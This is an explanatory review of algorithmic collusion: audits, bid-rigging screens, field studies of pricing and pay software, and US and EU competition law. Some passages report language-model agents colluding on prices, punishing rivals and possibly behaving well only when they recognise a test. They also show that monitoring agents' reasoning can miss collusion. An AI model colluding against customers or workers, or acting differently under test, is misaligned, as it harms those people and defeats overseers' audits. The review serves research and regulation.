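Reading a language model's explanations of its choices might seem easier than copying a market. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two sellers, and eight of them in markets with three. A separate language model read each agent's reasoning and listed the influences the agent described, such as the rival's price affecting its own. Statistical tests then produced a second list, showing which past values actually helped predict later ones. A score of 1 means the two lists agree.

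In the two-seller markets, GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.94, and a profit index of 0.56. An inspector who looked only for reasoning that didn't fit the behaviour would not have flagged it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index, 0.98, and a below-average score of 0.68. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the score and the profit index was −0.30, which is not significant (p = 0.43).

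Lee and Park's results support their conclusion that monitoring an agent's reasoning can't serve as a safeguard by itself, but not the claim in their subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion". The Claude agents openly wrote about cooperating and then priced accordingly, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the text. Nine models are also too few to rule out a link between faithful reasoning and collusion.

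Reading what agents write can also raise false alarms. In Tran and Yu's experiments, several open models mentioned price wars or retaliation, one of them in about 16 percent of its responses, but none retaliated. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B traders send each other messages, about 80 percent of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened the other or responded to a forced deviation. GPT-5.2, which did retaliate, mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses.

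What an agent writes has some bearing on what it does, since the sentences that Fish and colleagues planted in agents' notes changed the agents' prices. The text can help an investigator decide which agents to test and what kind of deviation to force. But only an agent's behaviour can show whether it would do what it writes.

### An audit of one firm's records

An authority usually can't copy a real market, so Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only the records of one firm's software. It estimates the firm's swap regret, which is the extra profit the firm could have made by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. If regret is close to zero, the firm was already making its most profitable response to the market, and Hartline and colleagues call it plausibly non-collusive.

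The test uses swap regret because ordinary regret can miss collusion, for example when a seller can tell its customers apart. Suppose two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition, but collude at 0.66. The first seller can also recognise customers who are unwilling to pay much, and charges them 0.30. Ordinary regret misses the collusion because no single price would have earned this seller more than its combination of 0.30 and 0.66. Swap regret detects it because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66.

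For every period, the firm has to record its price, its sales and the probability with which its software could have chosen each price. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the software charges a price 1 percent of the time, for example, the auditor counts each sale at that price 100 times. This method requires every price to have some chance of being chosen, which a firm can arrange by adding a few random prices.

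A firm passes only if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is below a limit, and the estimates are very uncertain when the software rarely chooses some prices. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the highest is 1, the software chooses each at least 1 percent of the time, and the limit is 0.05. With the margin set for 95 percent confidence, even a firm with no regret would need about 6.8 billion periods to pass. That would take over 18 years at a million auctions a day, and an employer that sets pay once a month could never pass.

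Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) present an audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that doesn't require the firm to have tried every price. For a price the firm never charged, the audit assumes the highest sales that the records allow, so missing evidence counts against the firm. The audit still requires a great deal of data, and they consider it best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

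A failed audit doesn't prove enforced collusion. An employer that pays 20 for fear of retaliation has high regret, but so does one whose program never found the more profitable wage of 21. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because good algorithms are readily available, and a firm has little legitimate reason to use one that optimises badly. The audit is more useful for recognising market power that involves no collusion. An employer that pays little because its workers have few alternatives will pass if the low wage is its most profitable response.

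A firm can also pass when it shouldn't, because the auditor rarely knows its true costs and passes it if any cost in a plausible range would explain its prices. The equivalent for an employer is the value of what a worker produces, which is 30 on Dawid and colleagues' labour platform, where a wage of 12.4 gives an index of 0.5. If both employers pay 12.4, each earns 915 per period and could earn 980 by paying 16, so both should fail. But if the auditor thinks a worker's output might be worth only 22.8, then 12.4 is the most profitable reply to a rival's 12.4, and both pass. Hartline and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in simulations, where Q-learning sellers with supracompetitive prices had high regret when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely and low regret when the range of possible costs was too wide.

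### Screening bids for an unusually narrow spread

Screens check data from many firms for statistical traces of a cartel, and authorities have used them against bid rigging for years. A common one is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. According to *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of cartels in railway procurement, several studies found that this ratio falls while a cartel is active. Competing firms' bids differ because their costs differ, whereas the partners of a cartel's chosen winner only need to bid slightly more than the winner does.

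Suppose four builders compete for a contract and bid 100, 107, 115 and 122. The average is 111 and the standard deviation 9.6, so the coefficient of variation is 8.6 percent. If they rig the tender and bid 130, 133, 135 and 138, the coefficient drops to 2.5 percent. But if a fifth builder from outside the cartel also bids 112, it rises to 7.9 percent and the tender looks competitive.

*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) addresses this by calculating several screens for every possible group of three or four bids. The example has 15 such groups, and one contains just the four cartel members, with a coefficient of 2.5 percent. A machine-learning program then learns from past Swiss cases which combinations of values indicate a cartel. The researchers compared this method with two earlier ones on road-construction tenders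 from two Swiss cartels. The table shows the share of tenders each method classified correctly.

| Method | All bidders in the cartel | Some bidders outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two screens with fixed thresholds | little better than 50% | about 50% |
| Machine learning, all bids together | 81–83% | 61–77% |
| Machine learning, groups of bids | 81–83% | 67–84% |

The fixed thresholds' errors were mostly missed cartels. When firms outside the cartel also bid, the thresholds caught only 8 to 14 percent of the rigged tenders. Still, the Swiss competition commission opened an investigation in the See-Gaster region in 2013 essentially because of such a screen, and sanctioned eight firms in 2016. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) classifies groups of bidders instead of whole tenders, and its method was correct in 87 to 91 percent of Swiss cases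 and 85 to 90 percent of Italian ones.

A screen's flags are less reliable when cartels are rare. If 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and a screen correctly classifies 84 percent of both rigged and honest tenders, it flags 42 rigged tenders and 152 honest ones. Only about one flag in five is then correct, so a flag can justify further investigation but isn't enough evidence for a fine.

Bidding software may make screens that look for a narrow spread of bids even less reliable. The two identical programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price auctions both ended up bidding 0.95, so their bids had no spread even though they were competing fully. A narrow spread also doesn't show whether anyone would punish a deviation.

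To adapt the screen to wages, an authority could collect what employers in one area offer for the same job and calculate the coefficient of variation every quarter. A spread that narrows while pay falls behind pay in similar areas would be suspicious. A minimum wage, a collective agreement or a widely used salary survey can also narrow the spread, so the authority would have to account for these. It would also need new thresholds, estimated from known cases of wage-fixing, because thresholds from Swiss road building have no obvious meaning for pay. Employers that agree not to recruit each other's staff might leave the spread unchanged, so the authority would have to detect them by looking for an unexplained drop in the number of workers moving between those firms.

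### Who can run which test

An employer can test copies of its own agent but not of its rivals' agents. It can show the agent two wage histories that differ only in whether a rival gave a raise, then compare the wages it sets. On Dawid and colleagues' platform, an employer's most profitable wage rises by half of any raise by its rival, so a raise well above half the rival's would suggest that the agent is punishing the rival. The employer can also run two copies of its agent against each other, in case its competitors have bought the same product. Neither test shows how a rival using different software would react.

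A vendor that supplies several competitors has all their agents, so it can force a deviation in a simulation that includes them all. It would still need a realistic model of how workers or customers respond. If the agents can't be copied, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of the market or comparing the effects of real deviations across similar markets, though the results would be less precise.

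Screens are the easiest option for an authority because they need only bid or pay data, not the firms' cooperation. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority already screens for algorithmic collusion, but its *AI and collusion* (2026) describes screens as part of a wider set of evidence. It also advises firms to check the data their pricing software uses and, for language models, to try differently worded prompts.

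An authority with the necessary legal power could also require a firm to submit its agent to a forced-deviation test. Hartline and colleagues (2024) urge caution, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly in tests but not on the road. Pricing software could likewise behave well only when it recognises a test, and Lee and Park raise the same concern about language models. The regret audit avoids this problem by using records from normal operation, which is its main advantage in the few markets fast enough to supply the data.

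## Data from deployed software and what carries over to hiring and procurement

Researchers can rarely copy a real market and force one firm to deviate, so field studies compare prices or profits before and after firms adopt software, or between firms that use it and firms that don't. These studies show what customers actually pay, but leave more doubt about the cause. Most concern selling prices, one concerns bids, and none measures whether software has led rival employers to hold down wages.

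### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins. Stations don't announce that they have adopted such software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude-oil prices and to local weather. According to a summary of the accepted paper by two of its authors (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

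A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a more ambitious owner. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them.

On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. An increase of that size would add about 3 cents to a margin of 8 cents a litre. Other figures circulate because the estimates changed between drafts. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same colleagues put the increases at 9 percent overall and 28 percent in two-station markets.

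The software probably learned from experience. Its developers reveal little about how it works, but they advertise machine learning that trains on past prices and sales and keeps adjusting to results, mostly without human intervention. Germany also publishes what petrol stations charge, so a program can track every rival's prices.

Better demand forecasts can't easily explain the result, because they should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. The explanations that involve competition are harder to tell apart. Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but not to a price increase. This is consistent with learned punishment, but ordinary competitors also match price cuts.

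The stations may also have bought the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems, and Clark and Ershov confirm that the data don't show which station used which algorithm. A third possibility is that automated pricing softens competition without collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can set off a price increase this way. This explanation fits the German data less well, since margins in the small markets didn't rise until every station had adopted the software. The German study is good evidence that software led to less competitive prices, but it doesn't establish that the programs enforced those prices.

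### Online sellers that reset their prices

Pricing software for Amazon sellers mostly follows fixed rules. The seller chooses a minimum price and how much to undercut the cheapest rival, and the program applies the rule whenever a rival's price changes. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who began using these tools cut their own prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. Some of that fall might have happened anyway if sellers tend to buy the software when competition gets tougher.

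Two undercutting rules competing with each other quickly drive the price down to the minimum. Software companies therefore added resetting, which regularly raises the price, hoping that rivals would follow. A rival with an undercutting rule does follow, since its rule keeps its price just below the new one. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised market prices by 11.4 percent.

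In Musolff's model, the average price over such a cycle equals the monopoly price. For example, suppose the goods cost nothing to supply and customers buy 20 − p units at price p. A monopolist would then charge 10. If one seller resets to 16 and the two then undercut each other in steps of 1 until the price reaches 4, the average price on the way down is also 10.

Musolff could separate the effect of resetting from the circumstances in which merchants choose it because the software company's overloaded servers sometimes skipped scheduled resets. Competitors' prices were about 1.2 percent higher after a reset went ahead than after one was skipped, so resetting does raise rivals' prices. But people chose this rule because they hoped rivals would follow it, and the software didn't have to learn the strategy or punish rivals. Cycling was also still fairly rare, even among products with at least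 one merchant using these tools.

### Firms that build their own pricing software

Studies of one industry can't show how far AI pricing has spread. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by counting American job adverts that ask for AI skills and mention pricing. Their share of all adverts for pricing jobs was 0.12 percent in 2010, peaked at 1.61 percent in 2021 and was 1.34 percent in early 2024. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to post them.

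Firms that hired more of these workers also increased their markups faster. An increase of one percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with about 0.26 percent more markup growth between 2010 and 2023. The association was statistically significant only after controlling for the firm's starting characteristics, and medium-sized firms accounted for most of it.

Collusion isn't needed to explain this. In Adams and colleagues' model, a monopolist doesn't know exactly what its customers will pay and invests in AI to find out. The more it learns, the closer its price gets to the most profitable one. The adverts also don't show whether a firm's software learns, follows rules or uses competitors' data. They miss firms that buy software from a vendor, and buying from the same vendor is how competitors would come to share software.

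### Landlords and battery owners that share a vendor

Rental software in the United States pools data from competing landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data on which property managers had adopted pricing software, and on rents and occupancy in their buildings from 2005 to 2019. The software made rents follow the market more closely, so adopters charged less in downturns and more in recoveries.

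Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by all users of the same software maximising their joint profit, as a cartel would. The second explanation fitted better for landlords with the same software, but not for those with different software. They estimate the resulting rent increase at $25 a month per home across 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year.

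That amount is uncertain. In slides on the same study, Calder-Wang and Kim give $53 and add that their results are not forensic evidence of price fixing. White House economists estimated $70 a month in 2024, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The comparison of the two explanations also depends on correctly estimating tenants' willingness to move. If tenants are more reluctant than the model assumes, landlords who compete normally will appear to coordinate.

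Pooled data can also change rents without coordination. A landlord that sees only its own empty flats can't tell a local boom from a lucky month. If the software shows that demand is strong everywhere, each landlord may independently decide to raise its rent. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for separating this effect from collusion, but it is still a preliminary draft.

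The closest field evidence on bids comes from grid batteries, whose owners often leave bidding in electricity markets to outside software providers. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) measures how concentrated these providers are in each region by adding up the squares of their market shares, which gives 0.25 for four equal providers and 1 for a single one. Batteries' bids moved together more closely where the providers were more concentrated. A provider that applies one forecast to all its customers would produce this pattern without aiming for high prices, so similar bids alone don't show that buyers overpaid.

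### Software that sets pay

Ride-hailing platforms have the best-documented pay algorithms. *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a brief from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, describes an experiment in which Uber and Lyft drivers in California found that the platforms offered them different pay for the same work. A worker-led study estimated that California drivers earned $6.20 an hour. State law guarantees these drivers 120 percent of the local minimum wage for time spent on a job, but not for time spent waiting. Research involving Uber's chief economist found that women earned about 7 percent less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the assignment of riders depended on gender.

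These findings document low and unequal pay, but they don't compare it with what the platforms would pay if they competed harder for drivers. They also don't show that one platform holds pay down because of how the other would respond.

The same brief reports an audit of 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers, done to see whether such practices had spread beyond ride-hailing. The audit found 20 vendors whose products were "highly likely" to use machine learning to set pay from data on individual workers. Sixteen of the 20 link their products to payroll or personnel systems. Five of the vendors serve the customer service industry, four serve health care, and nine sell across several industries. The audit assessed what the products can do and did not measure wages, so it doesn't show how many workers are affected or by how much. It also didn't check whether competing employers use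 the same product.

An employer acting alone can pay each worker the least that worker will accept. Suppose two workers each produce output worth 30 an hour, and the lowest wages they would accept are 14 and 22. An employer that pays everyone the same has to pay 22 to hire both, and earns 16 an hour. If it uses software that predicts what each will accept, it can pay 14 and 22 and earn 24.

Collusion lowers the pay workers will accept. If a rival offered the first worker 20, that worker would no longer take 14. When two employers both refrain from such offers, workers have worse alternatives, and software that tailors pay to them becomes more profitable. But individual offers are hard for a rival to observe, which makes tacit collusion harder unless the employers share a vendor. An investigator can't distinguish collusion from tailored pay using one firm's payroll alone, and would have to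 find out why rivals don't offer the firm's underpaid workers more and what would happen if one did.

### What holds an employer cartel together

Economists have studied cartels of sellers far more than cartels of employers. *Wage Fixing* (Gottfries and Jarosch, 2025) models a group of employers that agree not to pay above a ceiling. Employers outside the cartel limit how far it can cut pay, because lower pay at the cartel makes it cheaper for them to recruit and they hire its workers away. The cartel does the most harm when it includes most employers in the area, when outsiders can't easily expand, and when unemployment is high. Outsiders benefit from the lower wages, so they have little reason to report the cartel.

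Gottfries and Jarosch estimate that collusion lowers wages by 2 to 3 percent in a market like American poultry processing, where the firms accused of fixing wages controlled over 90 percent of the relevant labour market. With unemployment at 10 percent instead of 6, the loss grows to about 6 percent. The pay cut in Dawid and colleagues' model is far larger, at 73 percent. Their model is useful for studying how programs learn, but not for predicting how much workers would lose.

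Law professors Masur and Posner, in *Horizontal Collusion and Parallel Wage Setting in Labor Markets*, argue that collusion should be more stable among employers than among sellers. A shop can offer a discount to new customers only and withdraw it later. An employer that pays newcomers more risks angering its existing staff, and a raise is hard to reverse because workers strongly resist pay cuts. In their example, a firm with 50 employees earning $100,000 each has to offer $110,000 to attract ten people from a competitor. If it must then raise everyone's pay to match, hiring the ten adds $1.6 million a year to its payroll, or $160,000 per hire.

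The same features also make retaliation expensive. A rival that responds by raising pay has to give the raise to all its own staff and can't easily reverse it, and if workers seldom change jobs, the raise won't attract many of them. Masur and Posner recognise these objections but think the higher stakes will discourage employers from raising pay above the collusive level. They call their hypothesis tentative.

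If wages are easier to raise than to cut, software that sets them couldn't do much of what was seen in simulations. Q-learning sellers punished a price cut with a few periods of low prices and then returned to high ones. The equivalent for an employer would be to raise salaries for a week and then restore the old level, which it can't do. It also can't let a program try random salaries and learn from the results. Bonuses, shift rates and pay for single tasks are flexible enough for both.

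### How real markets differ from the experiments

The table compares typical experimental conditions with three kinds of market in which software might choose wages or bids.

| Condition | Most experiments | Permanent jobs | Task platforms | Public tenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | two to five | depends on occupation and area | few in specialised tasks | often few qualified suppliers |
| Visibility of offers | full | partial | varies by platform | often full after the award |
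| Decisions | hundreds to millions | about one a year | many a day | from several a day to one in several years |
| Agents | usually alike | mostly unknown | mostly unknown | sometimes from one vendor |
| Weight on the next period's profit | often 0.95 | about 0.95 | almost 1 | from almost 1 (daily) to about 0.86 (every three years) |
| Response to a better offer | immediate | slow | weak in some estimates | lowest valid bid often wins |

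Experiments and field data agree best on the effect of the number of rivals. Simulated collusion usually weakened as sellers joined, the German study found its largest effects in markets with two or three stations, and resetting worked on Amazon with fewer than six serious competitors. An employer's rivals are harder to count because they depend on the job. A hospital competes with other hospitals for surgeons, but with local shops and hotels for cleaners. Most simulations also leave out employers outside the cartel, which limit the cartel's power in Gottfries and Jarosch's model.

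Employers set pay for most jobs too rarely for an agent to learn to collude by trial and error. Frick notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour, and the median price on Amazon lasts about 17 minutes. An employer that reviews salaries once a year would need 850,000 years to match the training of the Q-learning sellers, and 300 years to match the 300 periods that Fish and colleagues gave their language models. An agent in such a market could hold pay down only if it already had that tendency from general training, a simulated market or a vendor that had tuned it on other customers.

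Lee points out that research on algorithmic collusion almost entirely studies markets where every firm runs the same algorithm. The rental and battery studies suggest that sharing software matters in practice too, so the most useful missing fact about pay software is how many competing employers buy it from the same vendor. Real firms can also decline to use an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Many did at first, but fewer did as they gained experience, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithm increased collusion.

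Impatience is unlikely to stop employers from colluding against workers. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a firm values a dollar of profit one year ahead at about 0.95 of a dollar today, the value used in many simulations, and a dollar one day ahead at almost a full dollar. Firms are less patient than this when their managers have to fill vacancies this quarter, or when a supplier doubts that a contract will come up again.

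When workers are less willing to change jobs, an employer gains less by outbidding a rival, so collusion is easier to sustain, but pay is already low, so colluding also gains employers less. Masur and Posner cite estimates for conventional jobs in which a 1 percent pay cut eventually costs an employer 2.5 to 5.8 percent of its workers. At those rates, an employer acting alone would pay between 71 and 85 percent of what the last worker hired produces. On some online platforms, the same cut is estimated to lose only 0.1 percent of workers, and an employer acting alone could already pay as little as 9 percent.

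### Publishing pay and bids

Raises and bonuses are often confidential, and employers can't respond to a rival's raise if they don't know about it. This secrecy is the only feature in Masur and Posner's comparison that makes collusion harder for employers than for sellers. Pay is becoming less secret as several American states require employers to disclose pay ranges and workers post their salaries on sites such as Glassdoor. Masur and Posner warn that this transparency may lower wages by helping employers watch each other. It also lets existing staff see what newcomers earn, which makes it more expensive to outbid a rival.

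Large American law firms show how fast employers can match a rival's raise when pay is public. Nearly all of them pay junior lawyers of the same seniority the same salary in every city. In 2000, a firm in northern California raised its pay, and after a short delay every other major firm matched it, which erased any recruiting advantage. The lawyers at these firms got a raise, but a firm that expects its rivals to match has less reason to raise pay first.

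Evidence that transparency encourages wage collusion is still thin. Masur and Posner cite a study in which employers shared pay information through a hiring platform and wages did not fall. They also cite work suggesting that transparency can lower pay without collusion, because an employer can more credibly refuse one person a raise if everyone else would then demand one too. So a fall in wages after a disclosure law would not be enough to show collusion. In the simulated labour platform, wages fell just as far when employers couldn't see each other's pay.

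The form of disclosure also matters. An advert offering $95,000 to $125,000 doesn't reveal that an employer has raised its usual salary from $100,000 to $110,000. Software that reads thousands of adverts and salary reports might detect the change, but a single employer's raise would be hard to distinguish from a change in the kind of people that employer hires.

Published tender results are more precise, since they can include every bidder's name and price. Musolff notes that publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete in Denmark reduced price competition. Clark and Ershov write that published petrol prices give algorithms both training data and a way to monitor rivals. An archive of old tenders could do the same for bidding agents. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated bidders became more competitive once they were told what bid would have won. Those bidders had no record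 of earlier auctions, though, and most commercial agents would.

### Two hospitals that compete for nurses

Suppose two hospitals in a remote town each employ 50 nurses at $100,000 a year, and each nurse is worth $180,000 a year to either hospital. Each hospital earns 50 × $80,000 = $4 million a year. As in Masur and Posner's example, a hospital that offers $110,000 attracts ten nurses from the other and also raises its existing nurses' pay to $110,000.

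| Pay | First hospital's profit | Second hospital's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay $100,000 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| First pays $110,000, second $100,000 | $4.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Both pay $110,000 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

If these are the only two salaries available, $110,000 is the competitive benchmark and $100,000 is the cartel benchmark. A hospital that raises its pay gains $0.2 million in the first year. Once the other hospital matches the raise, each earns $0.5 million a year less than before, because neither can cut pay again. Staying at $100,000 is more profitable if the discount factor is above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which almost any hospital would meet.

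Both labour-market frictions matter here. If a hospital could pay the higher salary to the ten newcomers alone, it would gain $0.7 million in the first year instead of $0.2 million. If nurses were as mobile as in the highest estimate above, the raise would attract 29 instead of ten, and the required discount factor would rise to 0.75. If a nurse were worth less than $160,000, neither hospital would gain by raising pay even if the other never responded, so pay of $100,000 would reflect each hospital's own power over wages rather than collusion.

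Software that reviews salaries once a year can't learn any of this by experiment. A language model might still recommend staying at $100,000 from the first year, since such models have warned of price wars that nobody had mentioned. To find out why, an investigator could show the agent the same records but tell it to consider only this year's profit. If it then recommends $110,000, its earlier recommendation was probably based on how it expected the other hospital to respond. Testing whether it matches the other hospital's raise would be less informative, because in this example matching is also the most profitable response for a single year.

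If the hospitals instead fill spare shifts through an app, they might post offers every hour, see each other's rates and lower their own again the next day. Both frictions that discourage raises would be weaker, so each hospital would be more tempted to outbid the other, but the other could retaliate quickly and at little cost. This version is much closer to the pricing experiments. The main limit on how far pay could fall would be nurses' ability to refuse a shift or work for an agency.

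### Three suppliers of road salt

Suppose three suppliers use bidding agents in a town's tenders for road salt. Each contract costs a supplier 90 to fulfil, the town will pay at most 130, and a random draw settles ties. If all three bid 130, each wins a third of the time and earns 13.3 per tender on average. If one bids 129 instead, it wins for certain and earns 39.

If the town publishes every bid, the others notice undercutting at once. If they respond by bidding 90 from then on, no one makes a profit. Bidding 130 is then more profitable than undercutting if the discount factor is at least 1 − 13.3/39, or about 0.66.

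Now suppose the town tells each supplier only whether it won. A losing supplier can't tell bad luck from being undercut, so suppose the suppliers wait for eight losses in a row before they retaliate. A supplier that undercuts then earns 39 on each of eight tenders, and the required discount factor rises to 0.95. The suppliers will also sometimes retaliate by mistake, because even if everyone bids 130, a given supplier has a 4 percent chance of losing any particular eight tenders in a row.

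Secrecy is more likely to protect the town if it buys less often. With monthly tenders and interest of 5 percent a year, the discount factor is about 0.996, so the suppliers could sustain 130 with or without secrecy. With one tender a year, the factor is 0.952, barely above the minimum required, so either the risk of mistaken retaliation or a small chance that the town stops buying would make undercutting worthwhile.

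These thresholds show when collusion could last, but not whether bidding agents would learn to collude. An agent bidding in monthly tenders would make only 300 decisions in 25 years. Most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested as sellers didn't punish a rival's price cut. Without punishment, a supplier could safely undercut its rivals, whatever the town published. The risk of collusion would be greater if all three suppliers bought their agents from one vendor that had trained them on the archive of past tenders, or in markets such as electricity, where software bids often enough to learn from its own results.

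## How competition law treats collusion without an agreement

The three road-salt suppliers could all bid 130 for years, each knowing that the others would respond to a lower bid by dropping to 90. Their managers would commit a crime in the United States if they agreed on 130 over the phone. The suppliers would probably break no cartel law if their software arrived at the same bid by studying past tenders, although the town would pay just as much.

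### Why a threat is not an agreement

The main American cartel law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling on hotel software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit repeated the usual descriptions of an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement doesn't have to be written, and plaintiffs can prove it with circumstantial evidence.

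Article 101 of the EU treaty goes slightly further and covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice uses this term for firms that knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but don't reach an agreement. A concerted practice still requires direct or indirect contact between the firms. A firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do if there is no such contact.

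Firms that merely act alike are usually within the law, even if each is watching the others. An American plaintiff without direct proof of an agreement must show what courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

These factors fit badly with the economics of collusion. Passing up an otherwise profitable raise seems to go against an employer's interest, but if the employer expects its rival to retaliate, holding pay down is the profitable choice and no conspiracy is needed to explain it. The Third Circuit accepts this reasoning for markets with few firms, where motive and apparent action against self-interest may show only that competitors watch each other. So if a forced-deviation test showed that the rival's agent punishes raises, the result would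 give an economist good evidence of enforced collusion while also giving the employer a lawful explanation for its low wage.

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended this gap in 1962. He argued that a firm that allows for its rivals' reactions is behaving rationally, and that a court has no sensible way to order it to stop. A judge would have to tell an employer to set pay as if its rival would never respond, or else choose the wage for it. Turner's argument is weaker for software, because a court can order a firm to remove rivals' past wages from a program's input. That remedy may not work, though, because wages on the simulated labour platform of Dawid and colleagues fell just as far without that input.

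### The same rules for employers and buyers

American courts have applied the Sherman Act to employers since 1926, when the Supreme Court unanimously condemned an agreement among ship owners that limited seamen's wages (Hovenkamp, 2026, *Antitrust and Worker Welfare*). Later courts extended the rule to oil companies that exchanged salary data to hold down geologists' pay. Agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff are also illegal, even between firms that sell quite different things, such as eBay and the software company Intuit.

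An employer cartel can't defend itself by pointing out that lower wages let it charge customers less, but Hovenkamp notes that juries and some judges have trouble seeing low pay as a harm, since competition law usually aims at low prices. The government had a poor record in criminal cases until 2025, when it won a conviction for fixing home-care nurses' wages.

Article 101 names the fixing of "purchase or selling prices" in its first example of a forbidden agreement. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to recruit each other's employees. Both laws also cover rigged bids, whether the bidders are buying or selling.

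### When people agree and software carries it out

The requirement to prove an agreement protects rival firms to different degrees, depending on how their software came to coordinate. The table ranks four situations from easiest to hardest to prosecute.

| Situation | US Section 1 | EU Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| People agree and use software to carry it out | unlawful | unlawful |
| Rivals share a vendor | depends on signs of an agreement, such as pooled private data | unlawful if they knowingly exchange sensitive data through the vendor |
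| Agents agree by message | probably unlawful, but untested | probably unlawful, but untested |
| Agents only observe each other | usually lawful | usually lawful, though Article 102 may apply |

The easiest case for the law is an ordinary cartel that uses software to run more smoothly. The CMA describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their pricing software to carry out the agreement. Two hospitals that agreed to pay nurses $100,000 and programmed their pay software to hold that figure would be in the same legal position. The investigator has to find the agreement, and the software's settings may help to prove it.

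### One hotel vendor and two appeals courts

Rivals that buy from the same vendor may never speak to each other, so a plaintiff has to show that the vendor connected them. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, its contracts as the spokes, and an agreement among the rivals as the rim. Without an agreement among the rivals, there is no cartel, even if they all buy from the same vendor.

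Two American appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotels that used software from the same company, Cendyn. The software forecasts demand and recommends room prices at least once a day. Guests sued Cendyn along with several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip in one case and several casino-hotels in Atlantic City in the other. Both cases concern selling prices. Each court had to decide only whether the guests' allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to continue, not whether collusion took place.

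| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals court and date | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
| Claim before the court | the separate licences together raised prices | the hotels agreed to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Did guests allege pooling of private data? | no | yes |
| Share of recommendations accepted, as alleged | 90% | 90% |
| Hotels began using the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
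| Outcome | dismissed | may continue |

In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another. They argued instead that many separate contracts with one software vendor, Cendyn, followed by higher prices, deserved a full antitrust examination. The judges disagreed, because a licence to use software doesn't stop a hotel from undercutting its neighbour or reduce its incentive to do so. They compared Cendyn to a market-research firm. If such a firm tells every hotel that guests like to sleep late, all of them may start selling late check-out, but they still compete for the same guests.

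The judges wrote that their analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. They did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by letting an outside company make binding decisions about its prices. This question will matter more as agents replace software that only recommends prices.

The guests in Atlantic City still claimed there was an agreement and supported the claim with more allegations. They said each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its unpublished prices and bookings, knowing its rivals did the same, and the software used all of this data to recommend prices. Staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so. A former Cendyn vice president had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

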